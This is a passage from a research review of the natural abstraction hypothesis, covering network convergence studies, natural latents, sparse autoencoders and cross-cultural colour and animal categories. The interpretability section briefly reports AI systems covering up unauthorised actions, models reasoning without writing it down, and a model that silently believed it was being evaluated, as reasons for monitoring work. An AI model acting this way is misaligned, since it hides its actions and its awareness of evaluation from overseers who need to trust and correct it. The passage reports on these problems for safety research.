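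They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour if the two models placed it at different relative distances. When a twofold difference halved the credit, 86% of the neighbour score remained. When a 10% difference removed about 60% of the credit, 39% remained, and when a 1% difference removed that much, only 6% did. These figures would fit a typical difference of roughly 15%, so the strictest tests mainly show that the distances are not exactly equal. A more informative result is that agreement on distances increased less with capability as the penalty became stricter.

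Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so this test is coarse, like the test with k = 3 on the cats. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. In a large collection, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When k was kept at 1% of the collection, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew.

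They also tested whether short captions caused the gap, by giving language models descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement between language and vision models improved until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Six language models agreed closely with one another on the order of items within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so the fine detail was not noise. Language and vision models arranged that detail differently.

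The trend with capability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the recent models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones. The trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to next-word prediction.

These results are much stronger evidence that models agree on categories such as "car" than that they share one complete representation. The convergence claim is about high-level concepts, so agreement on categories is roughly what it requires. Translation between the models also remains possible, because a function could map one model's representation to the other's even if the two arrange the members of a category differently. The translation theorem for natural latents concerns what information two agents have, which neither CKA nor neighbour overlap measures directly.

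### What separate networks have in common

A similarity score does not show which concepts models share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 162 vision models using 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. They split each model's pattern of similarities into 50 dimensions, each of which measures how strongly a photograph shows some property. They then matched dimensions between models and scored each by how consistently it recurred, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match in every other model.

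The scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Independent runs for the same model agreed only to about 0.84, so 0.54 is fairly high. People looked at the most typical photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions and found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Most of the most universal dimensions grouped objects by meaning. This is evidence for human-compatibility, since the dimensions that different networks share tend to be the ones people can name.

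However, the dimensions specific to one model accounted for as much of its pattern of similarities as the universal dimensions did. Much of what a vision model represents may therefore have no close counterpart in other models.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested translation itself, using models that encode a passage of text as a single list of numbers. They took a million passages encoded by one model and a million different passages encoded by another, so that no passage appeared in both sets. A network called vec2vec then learned to map both sets into a common space and back. It was trained to meet four requirements:

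1. Translated encodings should be indistinguishable from genuine ones.
2. An encoding mapped into the common space and back to its own model should be unchanged.
3. An encoding translated to the other model and back should also be unchanged.
4. Translation should preserve the similarities between passages.

They tested the result by translating encodings of new passages and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine encodings came from the same passage. For models built on different base networks, it did 82% to 100% of the time, compared with about once in 8,000 attempts by guessing. The method needed enough data. For one pair of models, accuracy was 1% with 10,000 encodings from one of the models and 81% with 50,000. Training was also unstable, so they used the best of several attempts.

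This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it shows that a translation exists and that a computer can find it without a dictionary. But the shared structure has limits. Accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60% on medical records, which differ greatly from the training passages. It ranged from 0% to 72% for translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text. All the models in the main test had also learned from human-written text.

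### Comparisons with brains

Brains and artificial networks differ in structure and in how they learn, so similarities between them are harder to attribute to a common design. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, compared the vision model DINOv3 with brain scans of eight people who each looked at about 10,000 pictures of scenes. They fitted a linear map from the model's activity to brain activity on some of the pictures and tested its predictions on the others.

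The correlation between predicted and actual activity, averaged over the brain locations in the scans, was 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterwards. At the best location it reached 0.45. The model's early layers matched areas that process simple visual features, and its later layers matched areas further along, including the prefrontal cortex. In recordings of magnetic fields from four other people, early layers matched the brain's first responses to a picture and later layers matched its later responses.

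Larger versions of the model matched the brain slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.107 at 1.1 billion parameters and 0.096 at 21 million. Gröger and colleagues note that a linear fit with many input dimensions can inflate the score, so such differences need careful interpretation. Mahner and colleagues found that those of their vision models with more universal dimensions better predicted neural activity in the visual cortex of macaques and people's judgments of which objects are similar. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain (2026)* uses unpaired translation to look for a geometry shared by different people's brains, without an artificial network as the standard.

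### Similar performance, different internals

Networks that perform similarly well can still generalize differently. In 2019 Thomas McCoy and two colleagues trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

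Networks can also use different algorithms for the same task. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and three colleagues studied small networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Some networks represented the numbers as angles on a circle and added the angles. Others averaged the two numbers' positions on the circle and computed the answer from the average. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned.

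The bird classifiers described earlier are an even clearer case, because one student matched its teacher's predictions but not its representation. Koepke and colleagues report that two 2025 papers, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, also found that networks can agree in function without matching internal representations. This limits what stitching can show, because a stitched network may perform well even though its two halves organise information differently.

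Such cases do not refute the convergence claim, which allows exceptions and concerns learners that need to make a wide range of predictions. A network that only does clock arithmetic has one narrow task, and nothing in the world forces it to learn one correct algorithm rather than another. The BERT result is harder to dismiss because BERT had already learned from a large body of general text. But its copies differed on a narrow skill that their additional training rarely tested, so the experiment does not show that they had different concepts of doctors or visits.

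### Separating the possible causes

Networks may agree for reasons other than the structure of the world. Many learn from overlapping data, most have similar designs, and nearly all learn from things people made. A language model could acquire the category "car" because people write about cars, even if a learner without access to human language would divide vehicles differently. Photographs also reflect people's choices of subject. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also introduce bias by often trying to build systems that imitate human reasoning.

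Scientific models offer some evidence about these causes, because many of them learn from calculations of atomic energies and forces instead of human text. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, including a few general language models. Some models received the positions of atoms and others a line of text encoding a molecule's structure, yet the two groups' representations still agreed significantly. Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best model.

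But which models were alike depended on the inputs. For materials like those in the training data, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture. For unfamiliar molecules, the models grouped by architecture instead. Nearly all of them performed poorly on these molecules and represented almost the same incomplete information. Networks can therefore be alike because they miss the same information. MACE-OFF was an exception to the general trend. It predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other strong models.

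A test could separate the possible causes of convergence by varying them independently. Researchers would train several networks, with different random starting weights, for each combination of architecture and data source. The sources would record the same scenes with different instruments, such as cameras, radar and laser scanners, and would contain no human-written labels or captions. If networks with different architectures and instruments still developed the same categories, the most likely cause would be the scenes themselves. Another group of networks would learn from a simulated world with different regularities, for example one in which the parts of an object do not move together. If the world determines the categories, these networks should agree with one another but not with the first group, whereas if the architecture determines them, the two groups should agree.

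None of the studies described here combines all these controls. Mahner and colleagues compared existing vision models to isolate the effects of architecture, objective and training data, and found that no single factor explained the universal dimensions. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so architecture alone is not enough to produce them. But the models learned mainly from ordinary photographs, so the comparison gives little evidence about learners trained on other kinds of data.

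Raugel and colleagues came closest to controlling the data. They trained three copies of a 300-million-parameter network from scratch, each on 10 million images. One copy learned from ordinary photographs such as street views and Instagram posts, one from satellite images, and one from microscope images of cells. The type of image affected how closely a network matched the brain, and the best match came from the largest model trained on the greatest number of ordinary photographs. But satellite and microscope images differ in subject as well as in instrument. With only one network for each type of image, it is also hard to rule out that chance variation between training runs caused some of the differences.

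## Direct tests and the search for natural concepts inside networks

Comparing trained networks can show that they resemble one another, but not whether they share the abstractions that Wentworth's theory specifies. Testing that requires calculating an environment's abstractions independently of any learner.

### The plan of 2021

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a type of experiment for each of Wentworth's three claims. To test abstractability, researchers would run a detailed simulation of a realistic system and count how many numbers are needed to carry the information relevant far away. To test human-compatibility, they would check whether people recognise what those numbers describe. To test convergence, they would train predictors or agents in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then look for those abstractions inside the trained systems. The results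 would suggest theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions, and new experiments would probe the cases the theorems didn't cover. A reader who reviewed the plan objected that it did not specify what would count as success or failure.

All of this required an algorithm that finds the information relevant at a distance. The calculation is easy in a linear system with normally distributed noise, and Wentworth already had a working program for linear systems. The covariances between two distant regions form a matrix, and its rank (the number of independent rows) is the number of quantities the summary must contain. For example, if two regions of 100 variables each are related only through three common causes, the rank is at most three. But in general the exact calculation is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

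He hoped to get around this by treating a complicated system as approximately linear within each small region. This failed because of chaos, which he considered the main reason that most information disappears. His September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* explains that looking at small regions doesn't reveal which information chaos erases, because chaos depends on how paths leave a region and later return to it.

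A rule that doubles a number at every step illustrates the problem. Suppose we know the starting number to within one part in a million. If the number can grow without limit, a start near 0.3 leads to about 315,000 after 20 steps and a start near 0.4 to about 419,000, so the two are easy to distinguish. If the number instead wraps around to zero whenever it reaches one, like the hand of a clock, the initial error covers the whole circle after 20 steps, and the result gives no information about the start. Both rules double small distances, so they look the same in any small region.

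Wentworth then returned to theory and proved the telephone theorem. In the same update he wrote that he felt very close to having a program that could take a simulation and return its natural abstractions. The program would have relied on the exponential form described earlier, for which he never found a valid proof.

### Calculating a natural latent by resampling

Wentworth and Lorell later found a way to calculate a natural latent without guessing in advance what it is. Their earlier definition of redundancy involved redrawing one variable at a time over many rounds, whereas this method redraws every variable once. It requires at least three observables and their joint distribution:

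1. Take the actual values of all the observables except X1, and calculate the distribution of X1 given those values.
2. Draw a new value, X′1, from that distribution.
3. Do the same for every other observable, always using the original values of the rest and never the new ones.
4. Treat the full list of new values, X′, as the latent, and calculate its mediation and redundancy errors.

Suppose the observables are three batches of ten flips of the same coin from the drawer. To redraw the first batch, one infers from the other two which coin it is, then flips that coin ten times. From the new flips, one can almost always tell which coin it was, but nothing else about the original flips. If a natural latent exists, redrawing preserves its value and replaces everything else with new noise.

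The main theorem is that X′ can't be much worse than the best natural latent. Redundancy here has the stochastic definition, so the redundancy error is the information that the other observables add about the latent for someone who already knows one of them. If some latent Λ has errors ε_med and ε_red, then the redundancy error of X′ is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. For three observables, the argument is as follows:

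1. Once X1 is known, X2 can provide at most ε_med + ε_red bits about X3. Whatever they share must go through Λ, apart from ε_med, and X1 already provides nearly everything the others could add about Λ.
2. A redrawn value has the same relation to the other two observables as the original value did, so the same limit applies to it. Any one observable therefore adds at most 2(ε_med + ε_red) bits about X′ for someone who knows the other two.
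3. Once Λ is known, each observable can therefore provide at most 3ε_med + 2ε_red bits about X′ beyond what the others provide. For all three observables together, this comes to 9ε_med + 6ε_red.
4. Replacing Λ with a single observable costs at most another ε_red, which gives the bound.

The mediation error of X′ never exceeds its redundancy error, so only redundancy needs to be checked. If X′ is a poor natural latent, no good one exists. The proof does not use the resampling step that Harwood and Gillen refuted, which redrew a latent rather than the observables.

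Wentworth and Lorell checked the method on a simulated quantity θ with a standard normal distribution and 24 measurements of it, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. They calculated the errors, in bits, for θ and for the latent that resampling produced.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, one measurement known | Redundancy error, all but one known |
|---|---|---|---|
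| θ | 0 | 2.139 | 0.0304 |
| X′ | 0.001 | 2.131 | 0.0301 |

The method worked, since X′ did slightly better than θ on redundancy and almost as well on mediation. But neither is a good natural latent over single measurements. One measurement provides 1.16 bits about θ and all 24 provide 3.30, and the difference is θ's redundancy error. According to the theorem, any latent with no mediation error must have a redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits here. Grouping the measurements into three batches of eight would reduce θ's redundancy error to 0.78 bits.

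This test checks the theorem, not the hypothesis, because the experimenters built θ into the system. In a realistic system, nobody knows the joint distribution. Generative models that fill in a missing part of a picture or text can approximate the redrawing, but estimating the errors in bits would still be hard with so many variables.

### Searching for groups of three variables

The first step of that argument supports a simpler search. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposes looking for groups of three variables in which conditioning on any one makes the other two nearly independent. Three variables with a good natural latent pass this test, and if three variables pass it, each is a stochastic natural latent over the other two. The test requires computing only three conditional mutual informations per group.

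Three single flips of the hidden coin would be a poor candidate, because any two flips share 0.32 bits of information and 0.09 of these remain once the third is known. With three batches of ten flips, any two batches share more than 0.99 bits, and less than 0.003 remain once the third is known.

Three unrelated variables pass the test trivially, so the search must also check that the variables share a substantial amount of information. A data set with 1,000 variables contains about 166 million groups of three, and with limited data some of them will pass by chance. The search also takes the variables as given, so a poor choice of variables could hide the concept.

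Wentworth and Lorell planned to calculate a deterministic latent from each group, but Lorell's proof shows only that the deterministic latent's total error is at most 96 times the stochastic latent's. For the batches of ten flips, that limit is about 0.8 bits, while a latent that names the coin has an error of only about 0.005 bits.

### The complaint about missing experiments

In 2023 Chan and colleagues called the lack of major tests a worrying sign, since the theory had originally been developed to test the hypothesis. They noted that Wentworth had seemed optimistic in April, September and December 2021 about running experiments soon. They suspected that ordinary interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, was already making more progress on the convergence claim.

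The comparisons of networks since 2024 have partly answered this complaint about the convergence claim, but it still largely applies to Wentworth's own definitions. The published calculations of mediation and redundancy errors are for coins, pairs of bits and normal variables, whose structure the researchers chose. No comparable figures seem to exist for a concept in a trained network.

*Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) comes closer to real data. It found that perception tasks share the redundancy of natural data, so different parts of an input carry much the same information about the right answer. This supports the idea that information useful to a learner is redundant. But the tasks were chosen in advance, and the paper did not test whether the parts of the input are independent of one another once the answer is known.

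### How sparse autoencoders work

Interpretability researchers start from the network and look for the concepts it represents. Single neurons often respond to seemingly unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, called a direction, and these patterns overlap.

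A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate directions from one layer's activity x:

1. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds constants and sets any negative results to zero. This gives the strengths f₁, …, f_m of m features, where m is usually much larger than the number of values in x.
2. A decoder rebuilds the activity as x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where c is a constant list and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one.
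3. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, which is the error in rebuilding the activity plus a penalty on the total strength of the features.

The penalty makes most strengths zero, so only a few features describe each input. The dᵢ form a dictionary, and researchers name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. One feature might respond to mentions of bridges and another to mistakes in computer code.

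There is some reason to hope that these features are natural abstractions. A dictionary consists of separate items, which fits the claim that abstractions are discrete, and sparsity can single out one set of axes where independence alone cannot. If "tree" is a natural abstraction and a network stores it as a direction, different dictionaries should contain that direction. But the theory of natural latents doesn't imply that networks store concepts as directions. The autoencoder is also trained to find a short description of the network's activity, which need not match the structure of the world.

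### Whether dictionaries find the same features

The simplest test is to train two dictionaries on the same activity of the same network. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this for the language model Llama 3 8B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features each, with different random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features were shared. The network was the same, so the differences must come from the dictionaries. This makes it hard to treat a typical feature as a concept the network itself uses, though the shared 30% are better candidates.

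Features also change with the size of the dictionary. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three in a larger dictionary. Such splitting is compatible with the hypothesis because concepts can form a hierarchy. For example, "dog" may be a natural latent over many dogs, and "poodle" over many poodles.

Absorption is a more serious problem. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 using features for words that begin with a given letter. A feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "short", because the feature for that word also represents its first letter. The penalty encourages this because it grows with the total strength of the active features. If the two features' directions are at right angles and both have strength 1, the total is 2, but a single feature pointing along their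 sum needs a strength of only 1.41. The autoencoder can therefore reduce its penalty by learning "begins with S, except for 'short'", a category that hardly any learner would otherwise find useful.

Engels and colleagues, cited in Henry's *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), found that language models represent certain concepts of time as circles, which one-dimensional features can't capture. Henry studied 35 models and seven concepts, such as negation and sentiment, and found that a concept often became easy to detect in several separate stretches of layers. A dictionary trained on one layer may therefore show only one stage of the concept's formation.

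Evidence that does not depend on dictionaries is also mixed. Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different starting weights and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across models. But Henry describes a 2026 study of 171 emotion concepts inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The concepts were arranged mainly by how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, as in human psychology, and manipulating them changed the model's behaviour. This is evidence that the model uses human concepts, but it could have learned them from the vast amount of human writing about emotions in its training data.

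### What the dictionaries leave out

Even a stable dictionary would be incomplete if it missed much of the network's activity. To measure how much is missed, researchers replace the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually reduced performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computing power. Studying how features interact requires replacing several layers at once, which could reduce performance further.

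The usual scores hide this because they compare the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activity altogether. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12 with the activity deleted. The reconstruction "recovers" 95% of the performance. But a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 can undo most of the progress from a huge increase in computing power, because each further reduction in loss takes far more computing power than the last. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that converting the loss to computing power is difficult because it's hard to find the right scaling curve for a model. He still thought the autoencoders could be useful.

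Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activity could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its size. The part a dictionary misses is therefore not just random noise. It could include natural abstractions, so their absence from the dictionary is weak evidence against them.

### The case for looking at neurons

Researchers at the company Goodfire have recently questioned whether dictionaries are necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, much of which came from the image network InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, which he attributes mostly to flaws in the network's design and to weak interpretability tools. With later design improvements, and the same model size and training data, he found that 99% to 100% of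 the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are also sparse and predictable, and that short descriptions can capture what they do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters notes that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that a small fraction of the activity accounts for most of the model's performance, though by Bushnaq's argument even an increase that small might correspond to a noticeable loss of computing power.

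If this account is right, we can learn little about the networks from the disagreement between dictionaries, because the categories came from the dictionaries and the underlying activity was already fairly clear. Readable neurons would also be evidence for human-compatibility. But finding readable neurons in one network does not show that different networks converge, and the small share of matching neurons in GPT-2 suggests that separate copies can divide their concepts among neurons differently.

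### Whether to start from the network or the world

Wentworth thinks most interpretability researchers start in the wrong place. In comments that Chan and colleagues quote, he describes interpretability as mainly a matter of matching structures inside a network to high-level structures in its environment. In his view, researchers therefore need a mathematical account of the environment's structures to know what to look for. Without one, he thinks, labelling part of a network a "tree detector" is nearly useless, because the phrase does not specify what would make the label correct.

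Natural latents could provide such a specification. One could test a supposed tree feature by checking whether its value can be inferred from each of several parts of a tree, and whether the parts are nearly independent once that value is known. A feature that responded only to green textures might pass the redundancy test on most photographs, but it would leave much of what the parts have in common unexplained.

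Chan and colleagues agreed that interpretability has to connect a network's internals to the world, but thought researchers were already doing this. People usually understand a network's inputs, so they can test what an internal unit means by tracing how the network transforms those inputs. For example, a neuron that seems to detect cars is more likely to do so if it gets input from neurons that detect windows above and wheels below. Chan and colleagues could not identify the crucial missing step Wentworth had in mind, though they accepted that his theory might eventually contribute to interpretability.

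The two approaches complement each other. Tracing a network's calculations can show that a neuron detects wheels, but not whether another learner would have any use for that concept. The theory of natural latents addresses that question, but it concerns only what information a network has. That information may be in a form nobody can read, as in the earlier example of an encrypted record.

### The shift in priorities

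On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had mainly tried to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but a complete account has proven difficult. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction.

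One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that researchers have to investigate real incidents, including attempts by AI systems to cover up unauthorised actions.

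Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether a model can detect that it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

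These changes are evidence against the hope that researchers could soon list all of a network's concepts. They are weaker evidence against the natural abstractions hypothesis, because a network could share people's main concepts and still combine them in ways too complicated to describe in full.

The method that now looks more promising translates a network's activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, yet the descriptions read like plausible explanations and became more informative as training continued. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed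 it was being evaluated but did not mention it.

The result supports human-compatibility, since ordinary words carried a useful part of the model's internal information. But both copies had already learned human language, so the experiment can't show that a learner without it would have the same concepts. The descriptions are also unstructured text, which Wentworth considers inadequate, and nothing in the training rewards them for being faithful. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be its primary line of defence.

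## How far human categories agree across cultures

Human societies have named the same colours, animals and household objects for thousands of years, often with little contact, so comparing their vocabularies is one way to test the convergence claim. However, people might agree on categories because they have similar senses, brains and bodily needs, or because their languages share ancestors or have borrowed from each other, whatever the structure of the world. Disagreement is stronger evidence, because if people can't converge on a concept, very different minds probably won't either. Chan and colleagues therefore expected psychology to be more useful for finding evidence against particular abstractions than for showing that all minds share them.

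Categories that partly overlap are a bigger problem for the hypothesis than categories that merge. A language with one word for both green and blue merges two English categories, and an English speaker can easily work out what the word covers. But if a word covers parts of several English categories, the English words are not enough to determine when it applies.

### Colour

In 1969 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay proposed that all languages draw their basic colour terms from the same eleven categories, which English calls black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. Their evidence came from 20 languages, 17 of which were written languages of industrialised societies. For most languages they tested only one speaker, in the San Francisco Bay area, and every speaker also knew English.

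Researchers began the World Color Survey in the late 1970s to correct these weaknesses. They asked an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages to name 330 coloured chips. In *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, Kay and Regier (2003) used the results to test whether colour terms from different languages cluster more than chance would predict. They located the centre of each term's range and measured its distance from the nearest term in each other language. For comparison, they rotated each language's set of terms around the colour circle by a random amount, which kept the relations between its terms but removed any agreement with other languages. The real terms were more tightly clustered than the terms in any of the 1,000 randomised versions. Individual speakers' categories were also centred about 2.5 times as often on the eleven chips that best match the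 English terms as on other chips.

These results describe averages, and many languages depart from them. Most of the survey's languages have a single term for green and blue, and the Zuni word for yellow also covers orange. These terms merge English categories, but according to *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has a category that covers parts of what English speakers call green, yellow and orange. Kay and Regier report that Berinmo speakers distinguish colours from memory better when a Berinmo boundary separates them, but not when an English one does, while English speakers show the reverse, so the difference extends beyond vocabulary. Agreement can be low even within a community. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, found that the Hadza,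 hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many colour samples unnamed and agreed little on the names of most of them.

Hue is continuous, so it is surprising that people agree as much as they do on how to divide it. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, proposed that colour vocabularies are close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. In their model, a speaker has a slightly blurred impression of a colour and chooses a word for it, and a listener uses the word to infer the colour. In information bottleneck terms, the word is the summary and the colour is the target. Complexity is the number of bits the words keep about the speaker's impression, so two equally common words that speakers apply consistently carry 1 bit, and eight such words carry 3. Accuracy is how much information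 the words give the listener about the colour, and each level of complexity sets a limit on it.

All the survey's languages, and American English, were close to this limit. Zaslavsky and colleagues also calculated the ideal vocabulary for each language's balance between simplicity and accuracy. For languages they had left out when fitting the model, the average difference between the real and ideal vocabularies was 0.18, where 0 means identical. An older theory, which measured complexity by counting colour terms, gave 0.47. As the weight on accuracy rises, the ideal vocabulary splits into more categories, so this weight alone accounts for much of the variation between languages.

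This theory explains partial agreement without assuming a single correct set of colour categories, since each balance has its own best vocabulary. But it measures the difference between colours by human perception, so it explains how people divide the colours they see. A learner with different sensors might divide light differently. People's interests also affect colour naming. Ratnasingam, Piantadosi and colleagues found in *Color naming across languages reflects color use* that speakers of all 110 languages communicate warm colours better than cool ones.

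### Eyes, communication and colour

An experiment with chains of learners gives some idea of the biases people bring to colour words. In 2013 Jing Xu and colleagues divided the 330 chips at random among two to six invented words. One participant learned the words from a sample of chips and then labelled all 330, and the next participant learned from those labels. They ran twenty chains of thirteen generations each. The vocabularies became more regular and came to resemble those in the World Color Survey. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) report in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* that the vocabularies also became highly efficient. However, the colour words participants already knew may have influenced them.

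Imel and Zaslavsky ran similar chains with large language models. The models also made random vocabularies more efficient, but most settled on very simple ones, and only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range found in people. These models were trained on a great deal of human writing about colour. The networks in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) are better evidence, because they developed their own signals while playing a game that required telling colours apart. Their colour names were about as efficient as human ones, but only if the signals were discrete, like words.

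Tests on monkeys can separate the effect of human-like eyes from that of language. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested four macaques, whose colour vision is nearly identical to that of humans. A monkey saw one of 64 colours and, after a short delay, got a reward for picking the same colour from four options. If it had a category centred on green, for example, its errors should lean towards that centre. Over about 209,000 trials, the monkeys' errors leaned towards peach and teal. However, the standard colour scale may not space colours evenly for a monkey's eye, and a model with uneven spacing fitted the errors better than a model with categories. The same analysis of human data did find evidence of shared categories.

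One monkey did have its own category, for pea green, so the method can detect categories. Garside and colleagues concluded that human-like colour vision is not enough to produce shared categories, and that language or some other cognitive ability is probably necessary. The study tested only four monkeys, and results for other species differ. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* describes an experiment in which pigeons sorted new colours into the groups they had learned. The boundaries stayed in nearly the same places when the training colours changed, but they may not match human ones. The results from monkeys and artificial networks suggest that colour categories come in large part from the need to communicate with a limited set of words. This is a weaker kind of convergence than the hypothesis proposes, because an AI system that never had to name colours might not develop the same categories.

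### Living things

Animals and plants come in species with gaps between them, so the hypothesis predicts more agreement about them than about colour. *Folkbiology in Endangered Languages* (Stringer 2024) describes a widely shared set of ranks, from kingdoms (animal) through life forms (bird) to generic kinds (goose) and sometimes narrower ones (snow goose). Some researchers doubt that life forms are comparable across languages. In 1965, however, Jared Diamond found that the lowest-level categories for vertebrates among the Fore people of New Guinea corresponded almost perfectly to scientific species.

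*Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* (Wilson and Kemp, 2024) compares the bird names of three unrelated languages with a standard scientific checklist from 1974. A folk category counts as an exact match if it corresponds to one group in the checklist, such as a species, genus or family.

| Language | Region | Folk categories | Exact matches |
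|---|---|---|---|
| Anindilyakwa | Northern Australia | 77 | 55 (71%) |
| Tlingit | Southeast Alaska | 86 | 76 (88%) |
| Zapotec | Southern Mexico | 68 | 51 (75%) |

A name that covers only one local species automatically counts as an exact match, so the percentages overstate the agreement. One of the mismatches is an overlap, in which the Anindilyakwa word *yukwurrijija* covers two kites, an eagle and a falcon, but not another falcon of the same genus.

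Folk and scientific categories could agree because both follow the structure of the world, or because human observers created both. Wilson and Kemp compared several ways of predicting whether two birds share a folk name. A 1974 bird checklist, which relies mainly on visible traits and behaviour, predicted this better than either an evolutionary tree or a 2023 version of the checklist influenced by genetics. Adding similarity in body measurements, such as weight and beak length, improved the predictions further. Folk categories therefore follow appearance more closely than ancestry, which supports the second explanation.

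This is only partly a problem for the hypothesis, which does not require categories to follow ancestry. Quails and buttonquails are not closely related, but they look alike, so grouping them may be useful to anyone who has to recognise them by sight. Wilson and Kemp also note that the traits of living things tend to occur together, so two people can attend to different traits and still judge the same animals to be similar. A category that observers can recover from different subsets of traits is redundant in Wentworth's sense. Folk observers have also noticed real distinctions before scientists did. The Iban people of Borneo had long distinguished two kinds of Marang tree before a recent genetic study confirmed the difference.

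Agreement is often lower for less conspicuous or less useful organisms:

- Kurya speakers in Tanzania distinguish several edible mushrooms much as scientists do, but have one name for any mushroom they consider inedible, according to *Folk taxonomy and use of mushrooms*.
- *Folk taxonomy and indigenous names for frogs in Zululand, South Africa* found that only three of nine one-word Zulu names for frogs matched a scientific group exactly.
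- In *Wild plant folk nomenclature of the Mongol herdsmen*, 53% of the plant names corresponded one-to-one to a scientific species or variety.
- *Folk knowledge of invertebrates in Central Europe* reports that people grouped harvestmen with cellar spiders, which belong to a different order but also have very long legs.

The mushroom names merge categories, showing how people's needs affect the level of detail without necessarily changing where the divisions lie. But with the long-legged animals, appearance led people to group species that scientists place far apart.

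### A thousand meanings in 41 languages

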